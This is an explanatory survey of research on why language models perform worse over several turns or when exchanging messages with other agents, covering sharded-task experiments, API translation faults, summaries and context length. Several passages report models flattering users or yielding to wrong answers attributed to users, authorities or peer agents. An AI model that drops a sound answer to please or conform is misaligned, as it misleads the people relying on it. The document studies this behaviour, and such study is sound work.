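# Why conversations with language models, and among them, get worse

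## How a conversation reaches a model, and what can go wrong in it

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a passage, it computes which piece of text is likely to come next, adds that piece, and repeats. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude use a model of this kind to reply to a person's messages. A message and its reply make one turn. Companies also connect models to each other, so that one drafts and another reviews, or several exchange arguments about an answer.

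Models often do worse on a task when it arrives in pieces over several turns than when it arrives in one complete message. *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) measured an average drop of 39% in fifteen models from 2024 and 2025. Models that exchange messages can also get answers wrong that they would have gotten right alone. "Degradation" means a fall in quality or correctness compared with the same task given in one message, or with the same models working alone. It does not include failure on a task the model could never do.

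### The transcript

A chat model keeps no memory of the conversation between turns. At each turn it receives the transcript again, including its own earlier replies, and continues it. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers who call the Claude models from their own software, describes the service as "stateless" by default, meaning that the programmer sends the full history with every request. OpenAI's *Conversation state* describes the same arrangement. In a demonstration on the University of Cambridge's teaching page *Keeping track of information*, a follow-up question about "point 1", sent without the history, produced a request to clarify which point 1 was meant.

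Both companies can also store the conversation on their own servers, so that the programmer sends only the new message. The transcript then sits somewhere else, but the model still works from it. OpenAI goes on charging for all the earlier tokens at every turn. (Tokens are the words and fragments of words in which a model takes in and produces text.)

Before the model can continue a conversation, software has to join the separate messages into one sequence of tokens. The rules for doing this are called a chat template. The *PLaMo 2 Technical Report* (2025) explains that a template has to specify how to represent the speakers and what to put between them. Special tokens mark where each speaker begins, and the model learns in training to treat them as structure. "User" and "assistant" are therefore labels inside the text. A third label, "system", marks the system prompt, which contains instructions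 that an application's developer usually places before the conversation and that take precedence over the user's.

Text labelled "assistant" may not have been written by the model. Anthropic tells programmers that they may write earlier assistant messages themselves, and OpenAI's *Create a conversation* describes assistant messages only as "presumed" to come from the model. Much of the research on degradation depends on this, because an experimenter can delete a model's past reply, reword it, or attribute it to another speaker, and then see what the model writes next.

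The context is all the text a model receives when it writes its next reply. The context window is the largest number of tokens that one request can hold, including the history and the new reply. According to Anthropic, the window reaches a million tokens for some Claude models, and chat applications may drop the oldest messages first to stay within it. The context can then lack a requirement from the first turn that the user still sees on the screen. Even text that fits may go unused, because accuracy and recall decline as the context grows.

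The same transcript does not always produce the same reply. The model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software draws one of them, a step called sampling. The temperature setting controls how far the draw may stray from the most likely token. At zero, the software always takes the most likely token, but replies can still vary. In *Position Matters More Than Channel*, Ni (2026) repeated a prompt at temperature zero on questions that the model got right only some of the time, and 5.2% of its correct answers were wrong on the second run.

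Developers usually also train a chat model on human preferences. People compare replies, and the training makes the kind they prefer more likely. People tend to give higher ratings to replies that affirm them. The training can therefore reward agreement with a user who is wrong, according to the summary of earlier work in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026).

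### Several agents

An agent is a language model with a role or a goal that can exchange messages with others or use tools. Agents are also connected by text, since software pastes what one agent has written into the context of the next. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies the simplest case, in which an "upstream" agent drafts an answer. A "downstream" agent then receives the draft along with the question and some evidence, such as retrieved passages, and writes the final version. In a debate, several agents answer, read each other's answers and answer again.

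Each agent has its own context, so the same message usually has the assistant label in its writer's transcript and a different label in its reader's. The reader has the message and its own evidence, but it can see only what the message includes about how the writer reached its conclusions. People often do not read these exchanges, so a mistake can pass through many agents before anyone notices it.

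### Technical and social causes

Some proposed causes of degradation, such as length, position and missing information, are technical, meaning they would have the same effect whichever author the transcript named. Others are social, meaning they depend on the text being another party's stated view or reaction, such as a user's objection or the agreement of several other agents. "Social" describes behaviour here and implies nothing about feelings.

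Researchers can separate the effect of the words from the effect of their named author by keeping the words the same and changing the name. If the model errs just as often, the name did not cause the errors.

Gong and colleagues ran this test with wrong drafts, presenting the same draft as a teammate's, as the output of an unverified tool, or with no source. They used questions that the receiving model answered correctly from its own evidence. GPT-4o mini, one of three receivers, got 1.6% of these questions wrong when it saw no draft, 26.6% with the teammate's draft, 25.0% with the tool's and 28.1% with the unattributed one. The harm came from the draft's contents. Its label made no reliable difference for any of the three receivers, although one of the other two changed so few answers that the test could have missed a modest difference.

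Labels have more effect when they give the source authority. Ni gave Qwen3.5-27B, a model with downloadable weights, a short note naming a wrong option in a multiple-choice question. Signing the note as the session organiser or a professor, instead of "another participant", raised the error rate by about 10 percentage points, and by about 25 when the note also gave a false argument. The two findings are compatible, since neither a teammate nor an unverified tool has special authority. But Ni tested only one model, and the signature no longer had a reliable effect with a second wording of the prompt.

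Shapira and colleagues attributed the same false claim to different sources and found that four leading models followed an apparently credible outside source more often than they followed the user. The models also followed a source more often when the prompt described it as having been more accurate in the past. A careful human reader would do much the same. So the test can show that attribution matters, but it cannot by itself show whether the models have a trained habit of agreeing or of weighting sources by reliability.

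A model's own earlier replies don't fit the distinction neatly. Their influence is technical by definition, because they aren't anyone else's view. But they are labeled with an author in the transcript, and changing that label sometimes changes what the model does.

In some experiments, it hardly matters whether a text is presented as the model's own or someone else's. Ni put a correct worked answer before the misleading note, which reduced the note's effect by 22.3 points when the answer appeared as the model's own previous turn and by 22.2 points when it appeared as another participant's solution. Satla and Nagaraj (2026), in *Labels, Sources and Routes*, found that models rated an identical answer about 0.1 point higher on a seven-point scale when the prompt called it their own. In a companion test, the models corrected every wrong answer under either label, so the test could not detect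 a difference between the labels.

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) report a much larger effect in *The Self-Correction Illusion*. They repeated a wrong claim from a model's own reasoning, byte for byte, as a user message, a tool's result or an entry in a memory block. Explicit corrections rose by 23 to 93 percentage points, with a significant gain in ten of twelve combinations of model and subject. However, they counted only replies that named and rejected the error, and models often reached the right final answer without mentioning it. The comparison condition also had no second copy of the claim, so the label was not the only difference. In a follow-up with one model, plain boundary marks with no role attached accounted for part of the gain. It seems best to treat reliance on earlier replies as a separate cause, and to check in each case whether the content or the label is responsible.

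### Why watching is not enough

Suppose a conversation about a piece of code has reached its twelfth turn and is going badly. The context is very long. It contains three failed versions of the program and the user's objections to each, and the original requirements are far back at the top. Any of these could explain a bad reply on the thirteenth turn, and they all built up together, so reading the conversation more closely will not tell them apart.

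A control condition is a comparison run that leaves out only the suspected cause. The simplest is an exact repeat of the original run. Satla and Nagaraj put 50 reasoning questions to GPT-4o, then repeated them with different labels on the answer options, and 11 answers changed. An exact repeat of the original prompt changed four, so some of the 11 changes may not be due to the labels. An average score can hide such changes. Here it was 39 out of 50 with both sets of labels, because five answers went from right to wrong and five from wrong to right.

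Other controls rule out a rival explanation. Laban and colleagues cut tasks into pieces to reveal them turn by turn, and the cutting and rewording might itself have lowered performance. To check, they also gave models all the pieces as a list in a single message. Models performed about 95% as well as they did with the original wording, so rewording could explain little of the loss.

Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, built a series of controls for the pressure of other people's answers. Six small open-weight models answered questions, saw one inserted block of text, and answered again. The table gives the share of initially correct answers that the models changed to wrong ones.

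| Text inserted before the second answer | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six neutral reminders, naming no answer | 19.7% |
| Six statements of the same wrong answer, with no speaker | 66.5% |
| The same statements, each from a numbered "person" | 57.4% |
| The same wrong answer from a panel of expert professors | 79.4% |

The models conformed nearly four times out of five when the statements came from a panel of experts (bottom row), but most of that conformity remains when the experts are removed. The panel adds 12.9 points to the effect of the bare statements, and attaching a "person" to each statement adds nothing. Without the middle row, a reader would credit the experts with the whole effect. The models were small, with between 1.5 and 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so the percentages may not carry over to larger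 ones, but tests of larger models would still need the comparison in the middle row.

The position of a misleading note in a conversation can affect a model's error rate more than whether the note is in the system prompt or the user's message. Researchers have often compared the same note in these two places and attributed the difference to authority. But the system prompt comes before the question, and the user's note usually came after it, so these comparisons changed both the note's position and its source. Ni varied the two separately. When the note contained a false argument, the error rate was 67.2% with the note before the question and 40.4% with it after the answer options. Moving the note between the system prompt and the user's message, at the same point in the text, changed the error rate by only 5.6 points.

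Removing a model's old replies shortens the context, so a test of their effect must also control for length. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) did this by replacing the old replies with filler of equal length. It started with 96 replies by GPT-5.2 that an automatic judge had flagged for carrying over something wrong or unwanted from an earlier turn. When the model wrote new replies with the filler in place, the judge flagged none of them. Regenerating the replies with the old ones still in place would probably have cleared a few cases, but hardly all 96.

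### The order of checks

A transcript is only text, so anyone who has one can run comparisons like these on their own conversation. The order of the comparisons matters because simpler faults can look like more interesting ones. For example, a model may seem to be giving in to the user when it has actually lost a requirement from its context.

The first check is whether the conversation made the results worse, which can be tested by giving the model the same task in one complete message several times and comparing the results. If it did, the next check is whether the necessary information was in the context, without being cut, and whether the model used it. The model may also have answered before it had the whole request, or misread what the user wanted. Only after checking for these problems is it worth removing or replacing the model's earlier replies to see whether it has been building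 on its own mistakes. The last check is whether the user's objections led it to abandon a sound answer.

When a conversation involves several agents, the same checks apply to each agent's context. Another check is to have an agent answer again without seeing the others' answers, because some answers change on a second attempt regardless of what the peers wrote. If the peers' messages do make the difference, the next step is to find what the agent adopted from them and how far the error spread. The last check is for faults in how the agents work together, such as drifting out of their roles, repeating each other, or handing over incomplete work.

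## Measuring the loss by giving one task in two ways

Laban and colleagues prepared several hundred tasks in two forms, one complete message and a set of pieces they call "shards", and graded the answers to both in the same way. They call the procedure "sharded simulation". They released the work in May 2025, and later experiments have reused their tasks.

### From one instruction to several pieces

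The researchers began with test tasks that have known answers. In one, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and the model being tested has to work out how long he needs to reach 60. A language model split each instruction into separate units of information, and the researchers discarded any instruction with fewer than three. The language model then reworded each unit as a short message that a person might type. The first message always gives the goal, in this case finding out when Jay will be ready for a snowball fight. Each later message adds one detail, such as the melting, and these messages have to make sense in any order.

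Rewording a task can lose information, so the researchers ran each task ten times in its original form, ten times as a list of the pieces in one message, and ten times with the list shuffled. They kept a task only if the scores on both lists were at least 80% of the original score. Two of the researchers then reviewed every task by hand and merged, split or rephrased pieces that sounded unnatural.

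### The simulated user and the scoring

In the simulated conversation, a small model, GPT-4o mini, plays the user. It has all the pieces and the conversation so far, and at each turn it chooses the piece that fits best and rephrases it. Its prompt describes a lazy user in a hurry who reveals at most one piece per message and never asks questions. If the tested model asks about something the pieces don't cover, the simulated user answers with something like "I don't know". The tested model isn't told that more information is coming.

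GPT-4o mini also sorts each reply into one of seven types: a complete attempt at an answer, a single clarifying question, a set of several questions, general discussion, a choice of answers for different cases, a refusal, or an empty reply. Only complete attempts are graded. GPT-4o mini first copies out just the answer, such as the number or the program, so that the surrounding explanation cannot affect the grade. The conversation ends when an attempt is correct or when the user has no pieces left.

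The conversation gets the score of its best attempt. This favours the conversation, since a task split into five pieces allows up to five attempts and a single message allows one. A lucky guess on the second turn counts in full, even if the model did not yet have the facts to justify it.

Three of the steps depend on GPT-4o mini, which makes mistakes. Laban and colleagues read a sample of the conversations and found mistakes in fewer than 5% of them. Fewer than 2% had mistakes that hurt the tested model, which is too few to produce a large loss.

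### FULL, CONCAT and SHARDED

FULL is the original instruction in one message, and SHARDED is the conversation just described. CONCAT lists all the pieces in one message, so it has the new wording but none of the delay. Any drop in performance from FULL to CONCAT measures the harm done by the rewording, and any further drop from CONCAT to SHARDED measures the harm done by spreading the task over several turns.

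The table gives scores out of 100, averaged over the models in the main experiment. Answers in the first four tasks are either right or wrong, while captions and summaries can earn partial credit.

| Task | FULL | CONCAT | SHARDED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a Python function | 72 | 66 | 51 |
| Writing a database query | 88 | 81 | 36 |
| Writing commands for other software | 90 | 89 | 51 |
| Solving a school mathematics problem | 87 | 86 | 60 |
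| Captioning a table | 36 | 36 | 24 |
| Summarising about twenty documents | 22 | 21 | 14 |

Overall, CONCAT kept 95.1% of the FULL performance, but the selection of tasks guaranteed part of this result because it had already removed tasks whose lists scored badly. Performance on the remaining tasks still fell far more when they were given over several turns. The rewording affected the three weakest models more, lowering their performance by about 8 to 14% relative to FULL.

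Going from CONCAT to SHARDED changes several things at once. The model has to reply before it has the whole request, its own earlier replies enter the context, and the details are scattered through a longer text. The comparison therefore measures how much worse the model does in conversation, but doesn't show which of these changes is responsible. Later sections describe edits to a conversation's history and other experiments designed to separate these causes.

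Spreading a task over several turns does not always cause a loss. Laban and colleagues gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini ten German sentences to translate, two per turn, and both did about as well as when they had the whole text at once. Each new pair of sentences left the earlier translation intact, whereas a new requirement for a database query can change the entire answer. The researchers suggest that the loss is greatest when a task has several requirements, involves producing something new, and cannot be solved one part at a time.

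### Average performance, aptitude and unreliability

An average score cannot tell a model that has lost the ability to do some tasks from one that now does all of them erratically. To separate the two, the researchers ran each instruction ten times under each condition and calculated three numbers. If the scores for one instruction are S₁ to S_N, where N is the number of runs, then:

- average performance P = (S₁ + S₂ + … + S_N) / N
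- aptitude A = the 90th percentile of the scores
- unreliability U = the 90th percentile minus the 10th percentile

About a tenth of runs score at or above the 90th percentile, and about a tenth score at or below the 10th percentile. The researchers calculate both percentiles for each instruction and then average each one over all the instructions.

The paper illustrates the difference with an invented set of ten instructions, each run ten times and scored 100 for success or 0 for failure. When each instruction is given in one message, nine succeed every time and one never does. The other three rows show different ways average performance could fall to 60 in conversation.

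| Case | How often the ten instructions succeed | P | A | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FULL | 9 always, 1 never | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| Situation 1 | 6 always, 4 never | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Situation 2 | 3 in six runs of ten, 6 in seven runs of ten, 1 never | 60 | 90 | 90 |
| Situation 3 | 3 always, 5 in six runs of ten, 2 never | 60 | 80 | 50 |

In situation 1, the model can no longer do three of the tasks, and trying again would not help. In situation 2, it can still do all nine, but any attempt may fail. An instruction with six successes and four failures has a 90th percentile of 100 and a 10th percentile of 0, so its unreliability is 100. With nine such instructions out of ten, the average unreliability is 90. The published example lists an unreliability of 60 for situation 3, but only five of its ten instructions vary between runs, so the formula gives 50.

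With right-or-wrong scoring and ten runs, these measures are coarse. If a model succeeds on an instruction in two runs out of ten, its aptitude and unreliability are both 100, the same as if it had succeeded in eight. High aptitude therefore means that the model sometimes succeeds, which may not be often enough for someone having a single conversation. Average performance is a better guide to what that person can expect.

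### The size of the loss in 2025

The average drop of 39% comes from more than 200,000 conversations, covering six kinds of task with about 100 instructions each. All fifteen models did worse on average in SHARDED than in FULL. Models that write out long reasoning before they answer had similar drops, 36% for OpenAI's o3 and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

The 39% loss comes from an average of ratios. For each model and task, the researchers divided the SHARDED score by the FULL score. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, kept 84% of its FULL score on Python functions, 35% on commands for other software, and 65.9% on average over the six tasks. The average over all fifteen models is 61%, a loss of 39%.

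In their introduction, Laban and colleagues also describe a fall from 90% to 65%, which is 25 points but only 28% of the starting score. The larger percentage in the headline matches the main results, where scores averaged over models and tasks are about 66 for FULL and 39 for SHARDED. That fall is also about 26 points, but it is 40% of the starting score because the starting score is much lower than 90.

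Most of the loss was in reliability. Aptitude fell by about 15%, while unreliability rose by 112%. For GPT-4.1, aptitude went from 82 to 71 and unreliability from 14 to 47. In single messages, the stronger models were also more consistent. In conversation this advantage almost disappeared, and the better and worse runs of the same task differed by about 50 points on average. A single conversation, good or bad, is therefore weak evidence of whether a model can do a task.

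#### Two pieces or eight

Giving a task one piece per message is extreme, and real users may supply more at a time. To see whether this matters, the researchers took 31 instructions with eight pieces each, merged the pieces into seven, six and so on, down to a single message, and tested two models. GPT-4o's unreliability was 19 with everything in one message, 49 with two pieces and 71 with eight. GPT-4o mini's was 32 with everything in one message, 45 with two pieces, 65 with three and 56 with eight.

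Laban and colleagues conclude that models get lost as soon as a task takes two turns, and that the number of pieces matters little after that. The first claim is well supported for these two models. The second fits GPT-4o less well, since its unreliability kept rising, though unevenly, as the number of pieces grew. These instructions were also more complex than most of the set, so a first message containing only half of one still leaves out a lot. Performance might drop less when a user splits a simpler task in two.

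#### Turning the temperature down

Setting the temperature to zero, so that the software no longer draws tokens at random, made replies to single messages much more reliable but left conversations unreliable. In a test of 40 instructions with 20 runs of each, GPT-4o's unreliability in single messages (FULL) fell from 17.8 to 2.8, and GPT-4o mini's from 16.0 to 6.8. In conversation, unreliability was still about 30 for both models, even when the simulated user's temperature was also zero.

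Even at temperature zero, a model's replies can differ slightly between runs, and these differences can grow over a conversation. One changed word in the first reply can lead the user to reveal a different piece of the task next, and the model then writes its second reply from a different transcript. A low temperature therefore doesn't guarantee that a conversation will go the same way twice, so comparisons between conversations still need several runs.

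### Newer models

In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the same six kinds of task, 627 instructions in all, on five models at temperature zero. On a scale from 0 to 1, the FULL score exceeded the SHARDED score by .137 for GPT-5.6 Luna, .164 for Grok 4.5, .193 for GPT-4o, .211 for DeepSeek V3.2 and .224 for Qwen3-14B. Grok 4.5 had the highest FULL score but not the smallest gap, so the model that does best on complete instructions may not lose the least in conversation.

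These gaps look small compared with the losses measured in 2025, but much of the difference comes from the experimental setup. GPT-4o was tested in both studies, and its gap in the earlier one was about .28. Li and colleagues also score only the final answer, so a correct attempt earlier in the conversation doesn't count, which should, if anything, widen the gap. It is safer to compare models within their results, where GPT-5.6 Luna's gap is 29% smaller than GPT-4o's. That is progress, but Luna still loses a substantial amount.

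*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found much larger losses. It adapted 414 of the original tasks, leaving out captions and summaries, and tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Again, only the final answer counted. Average accuracy was 91.7% when the task came in one message and 55.4% when it was spread over turns. That is a relative loss of 40%, almost the same as for the 2025 models on these four kinds of task.

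The average hides a sharp split between tasks:

| Model | Python functions | Database queries | Commands | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96 → 93 | 94 → 43 | 87 → 41 | 95 → 77 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99 → 99 | 99 → 42 | 98 → 38 | 97 → 73 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 97 → 88 | 94 → 42 | 95 → 51 | 95 → 65 |

In two of these three models, programming scores now barely drop in conversation. Chen and colleagues suggest that developers' recent work on coding in conversation may be the reason. Scores on database queries still drop as much as ever. Five of the eight models, from the open-weight Gemma 4 26B to Claude Sonnet 5, scored 42 or 43%, though all five had scored above 92% in a single message. Models of such different strength would not normally have such similar scores. Some of the pieces may be ambiguous, or the conversation may leave out something that the grader requires.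 A CONCAT version would have tested this, but the study's single-message controls do not include one.

The two studies also report different losses for GPT-5.6 Luna. Its losses average about 30 points over the four tasks in the table, but 13.7 over six tasks in the results of Li and colleagues. The two extra tasks, captions and summaries, cannot explain the gap, because even if Luna had lost nothing on them, its average over six tasks would still be about 20 points. Details of the set-up evidently change the result a lot, even with the same model and mostly the same tasks. A published percentage therefore poorly predicts the loss in anyone else's conversation, though the direction of the effect is much more dependable.

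The loss is smaller when the answer is a short fact. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, split 750 questions that each require several linked facts, and ran 1.5 million simulated conversations with ten models. They scored each conversation by its best attempt, using word overlap with the correct answer. Without documents to consult, the models lost 17% of their FULL score. They lost 11.7% when software searched a collection of documents at every turn for everything the user had said so far, and 16.3% when it searched for only the latest message. Unreliability rose by 47%, less than half the increase in the original experiment.

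*TurnFlow* (November 2026), which tested nine recent models, including Kimi K3, on 490 scenarios, describes a similar weakness. The models can give helpful replies at each turn and still fail to combine all the accumulated requirements in the final decision.

### How far a simulated user can stand for a person

In all these sharded conversations, the user is a scripted program that reveals the task in tidy pieces and has supplied everything the model needs by the last turn. *Found in Conversation* (2026), which trains models to close the gap, lists the same restrictions. The simulated user never changes its goal, takes anything back or brings in unrelated matters, and it rarely objects to a reply. The original tasks are all in English and have answers that a grader can check, so the results may not carry over to creative writing or open-ended advice.

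Laban and colleagues think their figures probably understate the problem, because real conversations are messier. They cite an experiment in which people who had to get a set task done through a chat window gave the complete instruction only 34% of the time. Chen and colleagues found that messier users also lower accuracy. When the user asked two clarifying questions that changed nothing, average accuracy fell by another 4.4 points. When the user proposed a change and then rejected it, accuracy was 8.1 points lower than in the undisturbed conversation. But a rejected proposal lowered accuracy nearly as much when the whole exchange was in a single message, so most of the 8.1-point drop has little to do with turns.

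But real users can also help in ways that the simulated one does not. A person can point out a wrong assumption at once, answer a question with more than one fact, or paste in the whole specification when the conversation goes badly. The simulated user follows a prompt that tells it to be lazy and reveal as little as possible. It is hard to know which of these differences matters more, so the loss in ordinary use could be larger or smaller than 39%.

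The choice of simulated user affects the score. In *PersonaChatBench*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 20 current models the same tasks with users of different temperaments, such as a well-informed patient and a private one with little time. In four of the five areas with task scores, a model's conversations on a given task all began with the same question and first reply. The gap in average score between the highest- and lowest-scoring types of user was 1.6 points in mathematics, 3.1 in financial advice, 7.0 in health, 8.1 in programming and 9.0 in customer service. Some gap between the highest and lowest of several averages would arise by chance, but individual models varied much more than the averages did. GPT-6 Astra completed 94.7% of customer-service tasks with users who doubted themselves and 72.0% with users who asked for reasons.

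The causes differ from one area to another, and a test with one cooperative user would miss them all. Well-informed patients volunteered test results that the others kept to themselves, so the model had more information. In customer service, some users left before the model had finished the job, and requests for reasons sometimes led it to pass the case to a manager unnecessarily. In financial advice, more of the good advice that the model had already given was lost in conversations with sceptical and contrarian users.

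Deng and colleagues also checked whether their simulated users kept to their assigned character and facts, and on average 95.7% of the conversations passed. The audit of the original sharded conversations was the same kind of check. These checks show that the program followed its script, but not that a person would have written the same messages.

Records of real conversations avoid this problem, but they don't include the same task given in a single complete message. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) uses follow-up questions that real patients asked. GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the next, and GPT-4o's fell from 58.2 to 50.2. The follow-up is a different question and may be harder, so we can't tell whether the conversation caused the drop.

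The same limit applies to failure rates in large collections of chats. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 labeled 100,000 English-language ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024 and marked 63% as containing some kind of failure. That figure can't be compared with the 39%, which is a relative loss on tasks that models can mostly do when they have the full instruction. The 63% includes failures on requests that the model would have got wrong anyway, and nearly two-thirds of the conversations had only one turn.

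Scoring the simulation by the best attempt assumes that the user can recognise the right answer and stop there. The logs give reason to doubt this. In 79% of the failed conversations, the user gave no sign that anything was wrong, and the figure was still 50% among those with several turns. Many real users would accept an earlier, wrong answer, or let a later reply replace a correct one. For them, it is more realistic to score the final answer or the one they use.

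We can also learn little about present failure rates from the old logs. When Potts and Sudhof gave 2,000 of the single-turn requests to four newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, fewer than 10% of the replies failed, compared with 41.7% of the original replies. They did not retest longer conversations because each new reply would have needed a new response from the user, and they were unwilling to assume that simulated responses would be valid.

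## Information that is missing, cut or overlooked

Users see the same thing on screen whether a requirement never reached the model or the model overlooked it, but the two problems need different fixes. For example, repeating an instruction won't help if the software deletes it every time.

### Changes on the way to the model

Applications often reach a model through a translator, a program that converts conversations from one company's format into another's. For example, a translator lets an application written for Anthropic's models use one of Google's. The formats mark instructions, tool results and errors differently. Translation can lose some of these marks, and the receiving service may still accept the request.

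*Testing Conversation Preservation Across LLM APIs* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker that compares a conversation before and after it is translated between APIs, the interfaces through which one program calls another. The checker applies fixed rules and needs no model. In a test, it found 76% of the planted faults and wrongly flagged 2% of the harmless changes.

When returning model replies to the application, translators changed the meaning of 391 of the 1,115 replies that the checker judged. Of these changes, 278 were avoidable because the application's format had a place for the missing information. An altered reply can affect every later turn, since the application usually sends it back to the model as part of the history. Of 685 translated requests to the model, 127 passed the format checks even though the translator had made an avoidable change to instructions, speaker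 roles or tool information without warning.

These rates come from requests that the researchers designed to combine many features, so they are weak evidence about ordinary traffic. With request types recorded from real coding agents, 4 of 98 translations had the same kind of fault as the 127.

In one experiment, after an agent lists some files with a command-line tool, the software around it inserts a system instruction that disables the tool and tells the agent to refuse any further use. The researchers wrote this instruction in 11 wordings and sent each through six translator configurations. Two kept the instruction intact, two stopped with an error, one deleted it without warning, and one turned it into an ordinary user message, also without warning. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite refused to use the tool in all 11 cases when the instruction arrived intact, and in none when it was missing. The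 instruction usually still worked as a user message, and refusals continued in five of six combinations of model and position. After a deletion, the application's own transcript would still show the instruction, so anyone reading it would conclude that the model had ignored it.

A translation fault does harm only if the task depends on the missing part. The researchers detected no drop in accuracy on 100 school mathematics problems.

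### Summaries in place of the conversation

When a conversation grows too long, many applications use compaction, which replaces the older turns with a summary. The summary often keeps a conclusion but drops the figures behind it. In *Reclaim Evaluation*, Kwon (2026) found that keeping a conclusion without its figures can be worse than keeping nothing.

In one of Kwon's problems, someone buys 7 notebooks at $4 and 9 pens at $2, which comes to $46. A false note gives the pens subtotal as $27, so the model arrives at a total of $55. After a few more turns, a new session starts with only a short memory of the old one, and the user says that the pens subtotal is wrong and needs rechecking. The model can work out the total again if the memory contains the prices and quantities, but not if it contains only the $55.

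Llama 3.1 8B and Grok 4.3 never recovered the right total when their memories kept only the conclusion. When the memories kept the purchases instead, under the same length limit, the models recovered it in at least 99% of runs. Padding the conclusion-only memories until they were at least as long as the others did not help.

No model could recover a total without the figures. When the memory was empty, Llama and Grok declined to answer every time. When it held only the old conclusion, Llama gave a wrong total in 17% of runs and Grok in 57%. Four models from OpenAI and Anthropic declined in both conditions, as long as they were free to. Kwon then required the answer to be a number, as many forms and software tools do. The table shows the results when the memory held only the conclusion.

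| Model | Wrong total when free to decline | Old wrong total repeated when a number was required |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 49% |
| Grok 4.3 | 57% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 85% |

When the memory was empty, the required number never matched the old total. The models still gave wrong numbers, but these were arbitrary. An inherited error is probably harder to notice because it is consistent with everything before it.

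Kwon planted the errors and wrote the memories from a template, so these results don't show how often a real summary leaves out the information needed for a later correction. They do give a reason to check whether a summary has kept the user's numbers and exact requirements, or only the model's conclusions from them.

Compaction can also bring information back into use. In *MIRAGE*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave an agent six pieces of visual evidence, such as charts and screenshots, and then continued the conversation on other topics. They asked the same questions at three conversation lengths and again after the first compaction, using a fresh copy of the conversation each time. The table gives the percentage of answerable questions for which the model gave both the right answer and the right source.

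| Model | 23,000 tokens | 50,000 tokens | 80,000 tokens | After compaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86 | 84 | 83 | 85 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47 | 44 | 41 | 36 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 72 | 61 | 41 | 38 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 70 | 54 | 18 | 44 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 54 | 18 | 1 | 34 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 57 | 34 | 29 | 29 |
| InternVL3.5-20B | 20 | 1 | 0 | 14 |

The two smallest Qwen models did much better after compaction than at 80,000 tokens, though still worse than at the start. Claude Haiku 4.5 got even worse after compaction. All the runs used the same agent software, so summaries from another program might help or harm different models.

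The agent could also look up stored evidence with a tool. When the researchers required the three Qwen models to do so before answering, their scores at 80,000 tokens rose by 14 to 21 points. After compaction, the same requirement lowered their scores by 8 to 26 points. In one case, a lookup that had returned the right chart before compaction returned nothing afterwards, so a tool call in the log doesn't prove that the model received the information. Even before compaction, the requirement made Qwen3-VL-30B far more likely at 80,000 tokens to answer questions that had no answer in the evidence.

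### Searching with only the latest message

Many assistants search a collection of documents before they reply. If the software uses only the user's latest message as the query, it may search for just a fragment of the question. In one conversation that Handa and Azad simulated, the user says that something was created by whoever voices Glenn Quagmire, a cartoon character, but only the earlier messages contain the question.

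The last search of a conversation found 51% of the passages needed when it used all the user's messages, and 43% when it used only the latest. A search for the original complete question found 57%. These are averages over six search methods. BM25, which matches keywords, was the one exception in answer quality, which fell less when the search used only the latest message. Earlier messages may add words that match the wrong passages.

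Together, the searches based on the latest message at each point in a conversation found 61% of the needed passages, more than the single search for the complete question, but the answers were still worse. Even when the searches for both versions of a question found every needed passage, the answers in the conversation scored 11.6 points lower.

Handa and Azad conclude that the models failed to combine evidence from separate turns, but some of that evidence may have been missing from the context. At each turn, the model received the messages, its own earlier replies, and the passages from the current search, but not those from earlier searches. A passage found on the second turn was therefore absent on the fourth, unless the model had repeated its contents in a reply. To tell whether a model failed to use evidence or didn't have it, one has to check which passages were in the context when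 it wrote its final answer.

### How much length matters

Even when the information is in the context, the amount of surrounding text may affect whether the model uses it. Researchers test this by keeping the task the same and adding irrelevant text. The results depend heavily on what they add.

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, padded the input with blank space, which contained nothing to distract the model. Scores mostly fell as the input grew, though there were exceptions, such as a Gemini model that did 8.6% better on school mathematics at 30,000 tokens. The researchers then hid the padding from the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. The task's tokens kept the positions they had with the padding. Scores fell again, and the researchers concluded that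 length alone hurts performance.

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, disputes this with tests of small open-weight models. In the main task, a long text contains one sentence giving a secret code, such as the river's, and the model has to supply the code at the end. Qwen2.5-1.5B was right at least 96% of the time at every length from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens when the padding was random words, random numbers or one repeated sentence. Hiding the same padding from attention cut its accuracy at 32,000 tokens to about half. But hiding the padding leaves long gaps between positions, and such gaps don't occur in training, so this method doesn't measure the effect of length alone.

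Blank space lowers scores for reasons other than length. On multiple-choice exam questions, the same model scored 59.1% without padding, 57.5% with about 4,000 tokens of neutral text, and 36.0% with as much blank space. Neutral text is therefore a fairer way to test the effect of length than either of the methods Du and colleagues used, at least for small models.

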